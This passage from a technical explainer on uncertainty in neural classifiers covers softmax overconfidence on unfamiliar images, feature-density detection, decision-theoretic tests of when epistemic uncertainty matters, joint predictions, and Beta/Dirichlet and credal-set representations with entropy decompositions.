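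Real images from other datasets produced a milder result. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test photographs, 0.80 on house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of objects. Confidence fell on both unfamiliar datasets but stayed far above the 0.10 that would represent complete ignorance among ten classes. Training a network to give equal probabilities on noise lowered its average confidence on house numbers to 0.26 but left it at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, so the effect of the training did not extend to all unfamiliar images.

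### Why confidence often falls anyway

Pearce and colleagues explain the drop by two tendencies of trained networks. A network's last layer compares a feature vector $h$, which the earlier layers compute from the input, with one weight vector $w_k$ per class. Ignoring constants, the logit is

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h = \|w_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. One tendency concerns the weight vectors, which end up roughly equal in length and evenly spaced. With three classes, they would point 120 degrees apart. This arrangement minimises a regularised version of the training loss, and it also leaves large areas between the classes where confidence is low.

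The other tendency is that the earlier layers act as a filter. They respond to whatever distinguishes the training classes from each other and discard most of the rest. An unfamiliar image rarely contains those distinguishing features, so its $h$ tends to be short. If it contains some of them, they usually occur in an odd combination, so $h$ points between the class vectors. For evenly spaced weight vectors of length 1, Pearce and colleagues approximate the highest softmax probability by

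$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left[-\|h\|\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)\right]},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle to the nearest class vector. With ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 gives a confidence of 0.9996. Halving the length and reducing the cosine to 0.5 gives 0.70.

Their experiments support both parts of this account. They trained small networks on three of the MNIST digits, with the weight vectors either fixed in various arrangements or learned freely, and used pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as unfamiliar inputs. All the networks reached about 99.5% accuracy, but only those with evenly spaced or freely learned vectors detected the clothing well. To test the filter, they gave another digit classifier 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy, but all had features resembling digits.

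This also explains why the one-measurement example is a poor guide to image classifiers. A single number has no features to filter, and the obvious way for it to be unusual is to be very large, which is the case the theorem covers.

The mechanism is far from perfect. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on each of five image datasets, using the other four as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy distinguished unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones with an average AUROC of 88.4%, ranging from 80.6% for the CIFAR-100 network to 96.3% for the MNIST network. A score based on how common an input's feature vector was in the training set raised the average to 92.6%. Pearce and colleagues attribute this 4.2-point gain to avoiding the softmax layer's confident extrapolation and its low confidence on familiar but ambiguous images. They attribute the remaining 7.4-point shortfall from a perfect score to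 unfamiliar images whose feature vectors coincide with those of familiar ones, which no score computed from those features could separate.

That split depends on how well they modelled the feature vectors. If a better model would have separated more images, some of the 7.4 points should be attributed to the softmax layer. When they repeated the test with networks pretrained on ImageNet, entropy reached 99.5%, but the datasets contained images of satellite views, cancer, pets, flowers and beans, which look nothing alike. They warn that their results concern unrelated datasets with little ambiguity, and that softmax confidence may work less well elsewhere.

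### Results for recent vision models

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the warning was justified. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), which reports results for classifiers that each cover a single domain, the AUROC of the highest softmax probability was 98% for colon images, 79% for food, 73% for tissue and only 56% for rocks. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the same measure averaged 82% over four sets of unfamiliar images for an ImageNet classifier built on a pretrained vision model. The energy score, which uses the level of the logits that softmax discards, averaged 88%.

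The hardest test comes from mistakes in ImageNet itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 validation images that show something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish labelled "electric ray". They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images, then counted how many of the 655 it also accepted. The highest softmax probability accepted 70.5% with EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers, and 80.2% with DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters. Neither larger models nor other detectors have solved the problem. The best of the 168 combinations of classifier and detector still accepted 64.4%.

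Better accuracy doesn't reliably make unfamiliar images easier to detect. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger compared 56 versions of one ImageNet network that differed only in their training. Averaged over 21 detectors, detection improved with accuracy up to the standard version's 76%, then declined slightly. They also split the familiar images by whether the network had classified them correctly. The highest softmax probability distinguished unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. For a detector based on distances between feature vectors, the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%. Low softmax confidence is therefore in good part a sign of difficulty in choosing a class, which familiar images can also cause.

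### Ambiguous and unfamiliar images can have the same entropy

A digit classifier should split its prediction evenly between 4 and 9 for a handwritten digit halfway between them, but it may do the same for a picture of a shirt. The entropy is then the same for both images, as with the two X-rays that both got 50%.

Standard benchmarks mostly hide this problem because they contain few ambiguous images. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, therefore built Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of digits that blend two originals and have several plausible labels. They trained three kinds of network on an equal mix of these digits and ordinary MNIST, then tested whether softmax entropy could distinguish the ambiguous digits from the clothing in Fashion-MNIST. The AUROC was 83% to 84% for all three networks. Entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be, but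 for the clothing it ranged from low to high.

Entropy on an unfamiliar input can also vary between networks trained on the same data. Suppose one network assigns all its probability for the shirt to 4, and another assigns it all to 9. Both have zero entropy on the shirt, which is lower than their entropy on the ambiguous digit. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version for ensembles. If two inputs have the same total uncertainty but the networks disagree more about one of them, at least one network must have lower softmax entropy on that input than on the other. The total is the sum of the disagreement and the networks' average entropy, so if the total is the same, more disagreement means lower average entropy.

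This confusion leads to worse choices when a system uses uncertainty to decide which images people should label next. Mukhoti and colleagues gave a network a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing the images with the highest softmax entropy never raised test accuracy above about 50%, while choosing the least familiar images by the method described below reached 70% with 240 labels. When the pool contained only ordinary digits, softmax entropy needed 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy, while the other method needed 160.

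These results fit with those of Pearce and colleagues better than their framing suggests. If hardly any familiar input is ambiguous, high entropy usually does indicate an unfamiliar one. Mukhoti and colleagues likewise observe that entropy measures one kind of uncertainty well when we already know the other is low. But we can't tell from the softmax output alone whether the other is low.

### Measuring unfamiliarity separately

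As a remedy, Mukhoti and colleagues propose Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which keeps the softmax output to measure ambiguity and adds a second score to measure unfamiliarity. It needs only one network and no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

1. Train a classifier with cross-entropy as usual, using an architecture that tends to keep different inputs apart in its features.
2. Run the training set through the finished network once and record each feature vector $h$. For each class $c$, compute its share of the examples $\pi_c$, the mean $\mu_c$ of its feature vectors, and their covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which describes how they spread around the mean.
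3. For a new input, compute the density of its feature vector under a mixture of one normal distribution per class:

$$q(h) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c).$$

4. If the density is low, treat the input as unfamiliar and do not trust the prediction. If it is high, read the softmax entropy as a measure of ambiguity.

In the example with one measurement, we can use $x$ itself as the feature. The density is then the average of the two normal curves.

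| Measurement | Confidence in the likelier group | Density | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0.50 | 0.24 | Familiar and ambiguous |
| $x = 1$ | 0.88 | 0.23 | Familiar and fairly clear |
| $x = 10$ | almost 1 | $5 \times 10^{-19}$ | Unfamiliar, so ignore the confidence |

Temperature scaling can still calibrate the softmax output, since it leaves the density unchanged. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the mixture that best describes the features generally does not give the best class probabilities, so the mixture should be fitted separately from the softmax layer and should not replace it.

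The next table gives their AUROCs in percent. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs. The last column uses the disagreement within an ensemble of five networks, or three for ImageNet.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy | Feature density | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 88.4 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
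| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4 | 87.5 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 81.5 | 83.1 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 50.7 | 59.4 | 55.5 |

Feature density did at least as well as the ensemble in every row, with a fraction of the compute. The last row is partly unfair to softmax, because the ImageNet-O images were selected because an ImageNet classifier was confidently wrong on them, but 59.4% is a poor score for any method.

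### What the density score assumes

The method fails if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, a problem known as *feature collapse*. To avoid it, distances between feature vectors should roughly reflect distances between inputs:

$$L\, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d(h_1, h_2) \;\le\; U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

for some positive constants $L$ and $U$. The lower bound stops the network from merging different inputs, and the upper bound stops it from overreacting to small changes. Mukhoti and colleagues encourage both with residual connections, which add a block's input back to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch distances. If a block $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $s < 1$, then $x + g(x)$ shrinks them by no more than a factor of $1-s$, so different inputs stay different. In their experiment with ambiguous digits,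 however, they let each convolutional layer stretch distances by up to a factor of 3. The argument therefore motivates the design but does not guarantee that it works.

Architecture made a large difference in that experiment. In a network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, feature density distinguished the clothing from the digits with an AUROC of 99.9%. The AUROC fell to 89% in VGG-16, an older network with neither feature, and to 71% in LeNet, a still simpler network, where feature density did worse than softmax entropy.

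The mixture also assumes that each class forms a single, roughly normal cluster, which is not always true in large modern models. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, a closely related score that measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class mean relative to the spread of the features. With DINOv3-7B, its basic form accepted 93.0% of their unfamiliar images as familiar, compared with 80.2% for the highest softmax probability. A variant that rescales the feature vectors to the same length and adjusts the distances accepted 64.4%. Feature-based scores can beat softmax confidence, but one has to check each score on the model in question.

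### Density does not describe the true class probabilities

Even a perfect density estimate measures only how common inputs like $x$ were in the training set, while epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the label probabilities $p^*(x)$. Mukhoti and colleagues call density a proxy because epistemic uncertainty should be high for an input unlike any in the training set and fall once similar inputs are added, while density starts low and rises.

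Density can still fail to track epistemic uncertainty. It is normalised, so it measures the share of training examples near an input, not their number. The two coins in the previous section, one tossed twice and the other 2,000 times, would have the same density, because every toss in each dataset has the same input. Mukhoti and colleagues found that density rose as they trained on larger subsets of their digits, but they retrained the network each time, so changes in its features may explain the rise.

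The number of similar training examples doesn't determine how reliable a prediction is, either. Suppose 100 training scans closely resemble a new one. If 50 of those patients needed a cast, the estimated probability has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, but if 99 of them did, it is about 1 point, even though the density can be the same in both cases. Conversely, a scan from a new machine may have a low density because of its contrast, even though the fracture is obvious and the network's 99% confidence is correct.

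For some inputs there may be no $p^*(x)$ to be uncertain about. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for inputs the data source can produce, because the probability of a label given an impossible input is undefined. For example, a shirt has no true probability of being a 4. A low density is still a good reason to reject the shirt. But when a rare scan does belong to the task, its low density doesn't indicate whether the true probability of needing a cast is known to lie between 45% and 55% or could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

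## Deciding whether a task needs epistemic uncertainty

What a doctor can do next determines whether she should care how well supported a 50% prediction is. For one common kind of decision, the strength of that support makes no difference.

### When the averaged prediction is enough

Suppose someone has to choose an action $a$ once, and its cost $\ell(a,k)$ depends only on the action and on which label $k$ turns out to be correct. Let $Q$ be a second-order distribution over the true class probabilities $p$, with average $\bar p$. The expected cost of the action is

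$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\Big[\sum_k p_k\,\ell(a,k)\Big] &= \sum_k \mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}[p_k]\;\ell(a,k)\\
&= \sum_k \bar p_k\,\ell(a,k).
\end{aligned}$$

An action's expected cost depends on $Q$ only through its average, $\bar p$, so any two beliefs with the same average rank the actions in the same order. Suppose missing a needed cast costs 10 and applying an unnecessary one costs 1. If there is a 50% chance that the cast is needed, applying it has an expected cost of 0.5 and not applying it has an expected cost of 5. The doctor should apply the cast whether the scan is ambiguous or the network can't interpret it. She needs only a softmax output close to $\bar p$. If the output is overconfident, she needs a better first-order prediction rather than a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

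The same argument covers the simplest form of abstention, which people often give as a reason for wanting epistemic uncertainty. Refusing to predict is one more action, with the same loss $\varepsilon$ for every label. If each error has a loss of 1, the best policy is to refuse whenever $1-\max_k \bar p_k$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) trace this kind of rule to Chow (1970) and show that its Bayesian version depends on total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues reach the same conclusion about ranking inputs for rejection. They add that researchers who evaluate measures of epistemic uncertainty with rejection curves are testing those measures on a task they don't suit.

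The derivation assumes a single decision with known costs, no chance to learn more, and someone who wants to minimise expected cost. The difference between the two scans can matter when one of these assumptions fails.

### Buying information

Suppose a correct call pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. With a prediction of 50%, the expected payoff is 0.5. Now suppose that, before making the call, one could pay to learn the true class probabilities for this case. The most that this would be worth is

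$$V = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\big[\max_k p_k\big] - \max_k \bar p_k .$$

If the true probability is 50%, learning this changes nothing, so $V = 0.5-0.5 = 0$. If it is either 0% or 100%, learning which one guarantees a correct prediction, so $V = 1-0.5 = 0.5$. Hofman et al. and Franc and Paplham both derive this formula as the measure of epistemic uncertainty when each error has a loss of 1. Franc and Paplham call it the expected *regret*, meaning the extra loss from not knowing the true probabilities.

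Spread in $Q$ matters here only if resolving it could change the decision. If the true probability of needing a cast is either 60% or 80%, with equal chances, the best decision is to cast in both cases, so $V=0$. Suppose instead that the beliefs stay the same but an unnecessary cast has a loss of 3 and a missed one a loss of 1, so that a cast is worthwhile only above 75%. Acting on the average of 70% then gives an expected loss of 0.7, while knowing the true probability would reduce it to 0.6 in either case, so $V=0.1$.

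It also matters what kind of information is for sale. An ideal radiologist who looks at the same scan can at best report $p^*(x)$, while a further test may settle the label itself. For a prediction of 50%, their values are:

| Scan | Ideal second reading of the same scan | Test that settles the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clear, but the network cannot read it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column requires only a calibrated softmax output. In this payoff scheme, no information can be worth more than $1-\max_k\bar p_k$ on average, so at 99% confidence a test that costs more than 0.01 is not worth running. Epistemic uncertainty matters for choosing between the two columns.

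Acting can also reveal information. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails. Each has a 50% chance of heads on its first toss. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should toss the second coin first, then keep tossing it if it lands heads and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. Over ten tosses, this strategy yields 7.25 heads on average, compared with 5 from the fair coin alone. It has no advantage if there is only one toss, as the expected-cost argument implies.

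Choosing which examples to label for training is harder, because a new label changes the predictions for many other inputs. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested choosing by regret on image datasets where several people had labelled every image, which let them calculate the true regret of each prediction. Labelling the images with the highest regret generally produced worse models than choosing images by standard scores such as softmax entropy, and on one collection of datasets it did little or no better than choosing at random. Labelling an image with high regret is of little use if no other inputs resemble it.

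### Linked outcomes and joint predictions

A hospital buys ten pumps of the same model, each with a predicted 50% chance of failing within a year. If the pumps fail independently and the 50% is a known failure rate, the chance that all ten fail is $0.5^{10} = 1/1024$. If instead they share a design that makes either all of them fail or none, with equal probability, that chance is $1/2$. The expected number of failures is five in both cases, so the average is enough for budgeting repairs but badly misleading for deciding whether to keep a spare of another model.

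Expected cost still settles what to do, but the outcome is now the whole list of ten results. What the hospital needs is a *joint prediction*, which gives a probability to each combination of labels. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_\tau$ it is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p_{y_t}(x_t)\Big],$$

where the expectation is over everything unknown about the true probabilities. Multiplying the separate softmax outputs gives the product of the averages, which is generally different. For two pumps of the same model with failure probability $p$, the chance that both fail is $\mathbb{E}[p^2] = \bar p^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p)$. That is 0.25 if the 50% is known and 0.5 if it is all-or-nothing, and the difference is exactly the variance that a single prediction leaves out. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) uses joint predictions in the same way, to distinguish a drawing that people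 really do see as either a rabbit or a duck from one that the network has too little data to classify.

A separate second-order distribution for each input isn't always enough either, because it doesn't show whether the same missing fact affects several inputs. Suppose the ten pumps are of ten different models, and each model either always fails or never fails, independently of the others. Every pump has the same $Q$ as before, with half its weight at 0 and half at 1, but the chance that all ten fail is again 1/1024.

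*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the inputs differ. A service recommends two of four films to a user who is equally likely to be type A or type B. Film 1 almost certainly pleases type A and displeases type B, and film 2 does the reverse. Film 3 pleases type A 73% of the time and type B 50%, and film 4 does the reverse. Films 3 and 4 are each more likely to please the user than film 1 or 2 (62% against 50%), but recommending both leaves a chance of about 13% that the user likes neither. Recommending films 1 and 2 makes it almost certain that the user likes one. The user's reactions to the films are independent once we know the type, so they are correlated only because we don't know it.

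Wen and colleagues also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on $\tau$ labels, choosing the best action under an approximate joint prediction loses at most $\sqrt{2d}$ in expected reward. Here $d$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal joint prediction to the approximate one, so a divergence of 0.005 limits the loss to 0.1. Accurate predictions for single inputs do not guarantee such a bound when the reward depends on several labels.

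Osband and colleagues found that methods with similar scores on single predictions can differ widely on joint predictions. Wen and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Wang and others which concluded that single-prediction scores almost entirely determined joint scores in practice, which would give the distinction little practical effect. Osband and colleagues generated random two-class problems and scored seven methods by how far their predictions diverged from the true probabilities. For one input at a time, all seven scored between 0.122 and 0.130. For ten at once, a single network scored 1.367, an ordinary ensemble 1.356, and an ensemble with a different random function added to each member 1.015. The best method scored 0.947 but needed far more computation. In a repeated-choice task like the one with the two coins, performance correlated strongly with the joint score and not significantly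 with the single-input score. The problems had only two-dimensional inputs, so the size of the gap may not carry over to images, but an ordinary test loss would have missed it.

### Deferral and caution

Abstaining at a fixed cost required only total uncertainty. The answer changes when the outcome of abstaining depends on the case. Suppose that the alternative to predicting is to ask an expert who knows $p^*(x)$ and charges a fee $\delta$. Let $T$ be the network's expected loss and $A$ the loss that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities. Deferring costs $A+\delta$, so it is worthwhile when

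$$T - A > \delta .$$

The left side is the expected regret. Franc and Paplham propose this rule, which abstains when regret exceeds a set threshold and can be read as deferral to an ideal expert. With a fee of 0.2, the doctor should send the radiologist the clear scan and keep the ambiguous one, even though both have the same softmax output.

Unlike the ideal expert, real experts make mistakes and may know things that are not in the image, such as how the patient fell. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that when a person has information the model lacks, probabilities based on the model's inputs alone are wrong from that person's perspective. A deferral rule should therefore depend on how well the expert does on each kind of case. A radiologist with the patient's history may well be worth consulting about the ambiguous scan.

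An organisation may also want to limit both its average error and its average regret while answering as many cases as possible. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule then thresholds a weighted sum,

$$(1-\lambda)A + \lambda E, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

where $A$ and $E$ are the true aleatoric and epistemic parts of the loss. A weight of $\lambda=\tfrac12$ gives abstention by total uncertainty, and $\lambda=1$ gives abstention by regret alone.

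The choice of $\lambda$ often matters less than one might expect. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10 test images that had about fifty human labels each. The rankings for avoiding errors and for avoiding regret had a correlation of 0.96, because the networks' expected loss and regret were high on nearly the same images. The correlation fell to 0.25 on one other dataset, when the networks had trained on the full distribution of human answers and most of their remaining loss was aleatoric. On the two datasets where separate estimates could help most, combining a method's two estimates closed only 4% and 9% of the gap left by its better single estimate. The theory gives good reasons to separate the two kinds of uncertainty when deferring, but current estimates seem too poor to provide much of the benefit.

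Some decision-makers minimize the loss under the worst plausible probability rather than the expected loss. Suppose that treating a patient always has a loss of 0.6, and leaving one untreated has a loss of 1 if the patient needed treatment. At a 50% probability of needing treatment, not treating has an expected loss of 0.5, so it is the better choice for both scans. But if the true probability for the scan that the network cannot read could be 100%, the worst plausible loss from not treating that patient is 1, so a cautious doctor would treat that patient and leave the other untreated.

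This departs from the usual theory of rational choice, so it needs a reason. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* suggests that people who are liable for individual decisions, such as those about specific patients, may particularly want to know the limits of the evidence. Another reason is that $Q$ rests on assumptions that may be impossible to check with single labels. The same paper describes a result by Kiyani and colleagues that, for someone who has only a prediction set, the cautious choice is the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the labels in the set. That rule does not distinguish between the two scans, because either could produce a set containing both "cast" and "no cast".

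### Whether two kinds of uncertainty are enough

The examples so far needed several different quantities. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that this is why the literature is confused. Researchers have used "epistemic" for measures based on density, on information and on variance, and in their view a two-way vocabulary is too coarse to keep these apart. They propose to start from the decision:

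1. Specify the possible actions, the unknown quantity and the loss.
2. Define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss achievable under current beliefs. Squared error gives the variance, and the logarithmic loss gives the entropy.
3. Specify how new data would arrive and how the model would learn from them. The reducible part of the uncertainty is its expected fall after unlimited new data, and the rest is irreducible.
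4. Evaluate the model against outside data, because its own uncertainty does not show whether its beliefs are right.

The third step resolves Young's counterexample with two inputs, because the reducible part now depends explicitly on where the new data come from. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating how much a realistic number of new labels would reduce uncertainty. They also show that mutual information, a popular score for choosing data, can be a poor estimate of the long-run reduction, even in simple models that allow exact calculation.

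Engineers have mostly kept the two terms. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend them as useful "from a pragmatic standpoint", and Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, consider it critical to model both kinds accurately when making decisions about reliability. Jessica adds that separating sources of uncertainty helps people communicate beliefs and debug models. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes a compromise, a single measure of risk that includes a term for the model's bias as judged from outside.

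The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Once the loss is fixed, the decision-theoretic approach gives the split into $A$ and $E$, and Paplhám and colleagues use both terms but insist that researchers state the decision. The terms seem good enough for a first diagnosis, such as whether to buy another scanner or label more scans, but they are too vague to specify what a classifier should compute.

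### Questions to ask about a task

1. Will someone act once on each prediction, with costs that depend only on the label and no way to learn more? If so, a calibrated softmax output is enough.
2. Could they get more information first, and would it be a new measurement, a better reading of the same input, or more training labels? The softmax output limits what a measurement can be worth, a better reading is worth the regret, and the value of a training label depends on how it would change other predictions.
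3. Does the cost depend on several outcomes together, or will today's result guide later choices? Then the system needs joint predictions, and one should test it on them.
4. What happens when the classifier abstains? If the cost is the same for every case, use total uncertainty. If an expert takes over, estimate how much better the expert would do on that kind of case.
5. Must a decision remain acceptable at the worst plausible probability? Then someone has to say which probabilities count as plausible, and a single softmax output cannot supply that range.

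## Representing uncertainty about class probabilities and splitting it into two numbers

If one coin lands heads once in 2 tosses and another lands heads 1,000 times in 2,000, the estimated probability of heads is 50% for both. A softmax output contains only this kind of estimate. A second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the probability itself, also represents how well the tosses support the estimate. We can calculate this distribution exactly for a coin but can only approximate it for a neural network, using the methods described in the next three sections.

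### A belief about a coin

Let $q$ be the probability of heads, and suppose that before the first toss every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. This starting belief is the *prior*. A particular sequence of $h$ heads and $t$ tails has probability $q^h(1-q)^t$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability and rescales the result, which gives the updated belief, or *posterior*:

$$Q(q) \;\propto\; q^{h}(1-q)^{t}.$$

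This is a Beta distribution with parameters $a = h+1$ and $b = t+1$. Any Beta distribution has

$$\text{mean } m = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{m(1-m)}{a+b+1}.$$

The coin with 1 head in 2 tosses gives Beta(2, 2), which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 9% to 91%. The coin with 1,000 heads in 2,000 tosses gives Beta(1001, 1001), which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.011. Its middle 95% runs from 47.8% to 52.2%.

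These two coins have the same average cross-entropy curve, $L(q)$, because averaging removes the number of tosses $n$. Their posterior densities differ because each is proportional to $e^{-nL(q)}$, which depends on $n$.

The posterior also distinguishes between the two coins for which Laplace's rule gave 75%. Two heads in two tosses give Beta(3, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.19, while 1,499 heads in 1,998 tosses give Beta(1500, 500), with a standard deviation of 0.010.

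### More than two classes

The Dirichlet distribution, used earlier as a second way to interpret a network's logits, extends this to $K$ classes. Observing a label of class $k$ adds 1 to the parameter $\alpha_k$. Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the parameters as pseudo-counts, or virtual observations of each label. The precision $\alpha_0$ is then the total count. The probability of class $k$ has mean $m_k = \alpha_k/\alpha_0$ and variance $m_k(1-m_k)/(\alpha_0+1)$.

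Suppose we start from a uniform prior, with every $\alpha_k = 1$, and then see seven patients with the same scan. Five needed a cast, two needed a splint and no one was in the "no treatment" class. The posterior is Dirichlet(6, 3, 1), whose mean is 60%, 30% and 10%. The standard deviation of the cast probability is 15 percentage points. A Dirichlet(600, 300, 100) has the same mean, but this standard deviation is only 1.5 points.

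A Dirichlet is limited in what it can express because, once its mean is fixed, the total count is the only parameter left. A radiologist might know that 60% of such patients need a cast but have no idea how the other 40% divide between a splint and no treatment. No Dirichlet distribution fits that belief, because a total count large enough to represent confidence in the 60% also implies confidence in the other two probabilities.

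Parameters below 1 shift the weight towards probabilities of 0 and 1. As $a$ and $b$ shrink together towards zero, Beta($a$, $b$) approaches a belief with half its weight at 0 and half at 1, like the belief about the clear scan that the network could not read.

### What the prior contributes

A uniform prior poorly describes what most people believe about coins. The next table compares its posterior means with those from Beta(50, 50), a prior for someone who thinks coins are nearly fair, and Beta(0.1, 0.1), a prior for someone who thinks each coin almost always lands the same way.

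| Prior | 2 heads in 2 tosses | 1,499 heads in 1,998 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 75% | 75.0% |
| Beta(50, 50) | 51% | 73.8% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 95% | 75.0% |

The prior hardly matters after many tosses, but it determines most of the answer after only two. This dependence matters because epistemic uncertainty is of interest mainly when data are scarce.

A uniform prior on $q$ does not avoid the problem, because it still implies a non-uniform prior on $q^2$, the probability of two heads in a row. If $q$ is uniform, $q^2$ has a 50% chance of being below 25%, rather than the 25% chance it would have if it were uniform.

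Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, point out that the same thing happens in a classifier. A uniform belief about the model generally gives non-uniform beliefs about its predictions, and these beliefs differ between inputs. For example, suppose a model with a single weight $w$ predicts $1/(1+e^{-wx})$, and $w$ is uniform between −10 and 10. At $x=0.1$, every prediction lies between 27% and 73%. At $x=1$, there is a 71% chance that the prediction is below 5% or above 95%, although nobody chose to treat the two inputs differently.

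### Sets instead of distributions

Another drawback of describing ignorance with a uniform distribution is that the same distribution can also describe knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might adopt a uniform $Q$, but so might someone who knows that the coin comes from a factory whose coins have biases spread evenly from 0 to 1. The main alternative, a *credal set*, can distinguish these two people because it is a set of candidate probability distributions with no weights attached. The person who knows nothing has the whole interval from 0 to 1, while the person who knows about the factory still has a uniform distribution.

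Measuring uncertainty is harder for sets because there is nothing to average over. Suppose the candidates for the probability of heads run from 50% to 90%. Hofman and colleagues describe two older ways to split the uncertainty. Both take the highest entropy in the set as the total, which is 1 bit here, at 50%. (Bits are entropies with logarithms to base 2, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats.)

- One split takes the lowest entropy in the set as the aleatoric part. This is 0.47 bits, at 90%, which leaves 0.53 bits as epistemic.
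- The other uses the *generalised Hartley measure* for the epistemic part. Every candidate gives at least 50% to heads and at least 10% to tails, so the set leaves 40% uncommitted. With two classes the measure equals this share in bits, 0.40, and the aleatoric part is the remaining 0.60.

For the whole interval from 0 to 1, both splits give 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty and no aleatoric uncertainty, which suits complete ignorance well. But in general, the part that each split obtains by subtraction lacks most of the desirable properties, and Hofman and colleagues conclude that nobody has found a fully satisfactory split of this kind.

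Credal sets also need a rule for which candidates to include. One head and one tail rule out only $q=0$ and $q=1$, and so do 1,000 of each. If we keep the values that make the data at least 15% as probable as the best value does, the set runs from 4% to 96% after 2 tosses and from 47.8% to 52.2% after 2,000, but the 15% threshold is a choice. If we start from a set of priors instead, we still need a rule for which priors to include. If the set contains every Beta prior, the posterior mean can still be anywhere between 0 and 1 after any number of tosses.

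### Splitting the entropy

Most work on neural classifiers uses second-order distributions and measures uncertainty by entropy. Let $p$ be a class-probability vector drawn from $Q$ and $\bar p$ the average of these vectors. The total uncertainty is $H(\bar p)$. Since $\bar p_k = \mathbb{E}[p_k]$, we can write it as

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k p_k \log \bar p_k\Big].$$

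The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy of predicting $\bar p$ when the truth is $p$. Splitting it into an entropy and a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as before, gives

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \bar p)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The same identity appeared earlier for a calibrated classifier, but the average there was over inputs that received the same prediction, whereas the average here is over a belief about one input.

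The last term is the *mutual information* between the label and $p$. It is the average amount by which learning $p$ would reduce uncertainty about the label. It is symmetric, so it also measures how much seeing one label would reveal about $p$, on average. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* traces its popularity as a measure of epistemic uncertainty to work by Gal and colleagues in 2016 and 2017. They took it from research on choosing training data, where it is called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

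For the two coins, the split in nats is as follows.

| Coin | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 tosses | 0.693 | 0.583 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 heads in 2,000 tosses | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.00025 |

The epistemic part falls by a factor of about 440, but the total stays the same, and a softmax output can give only the total.

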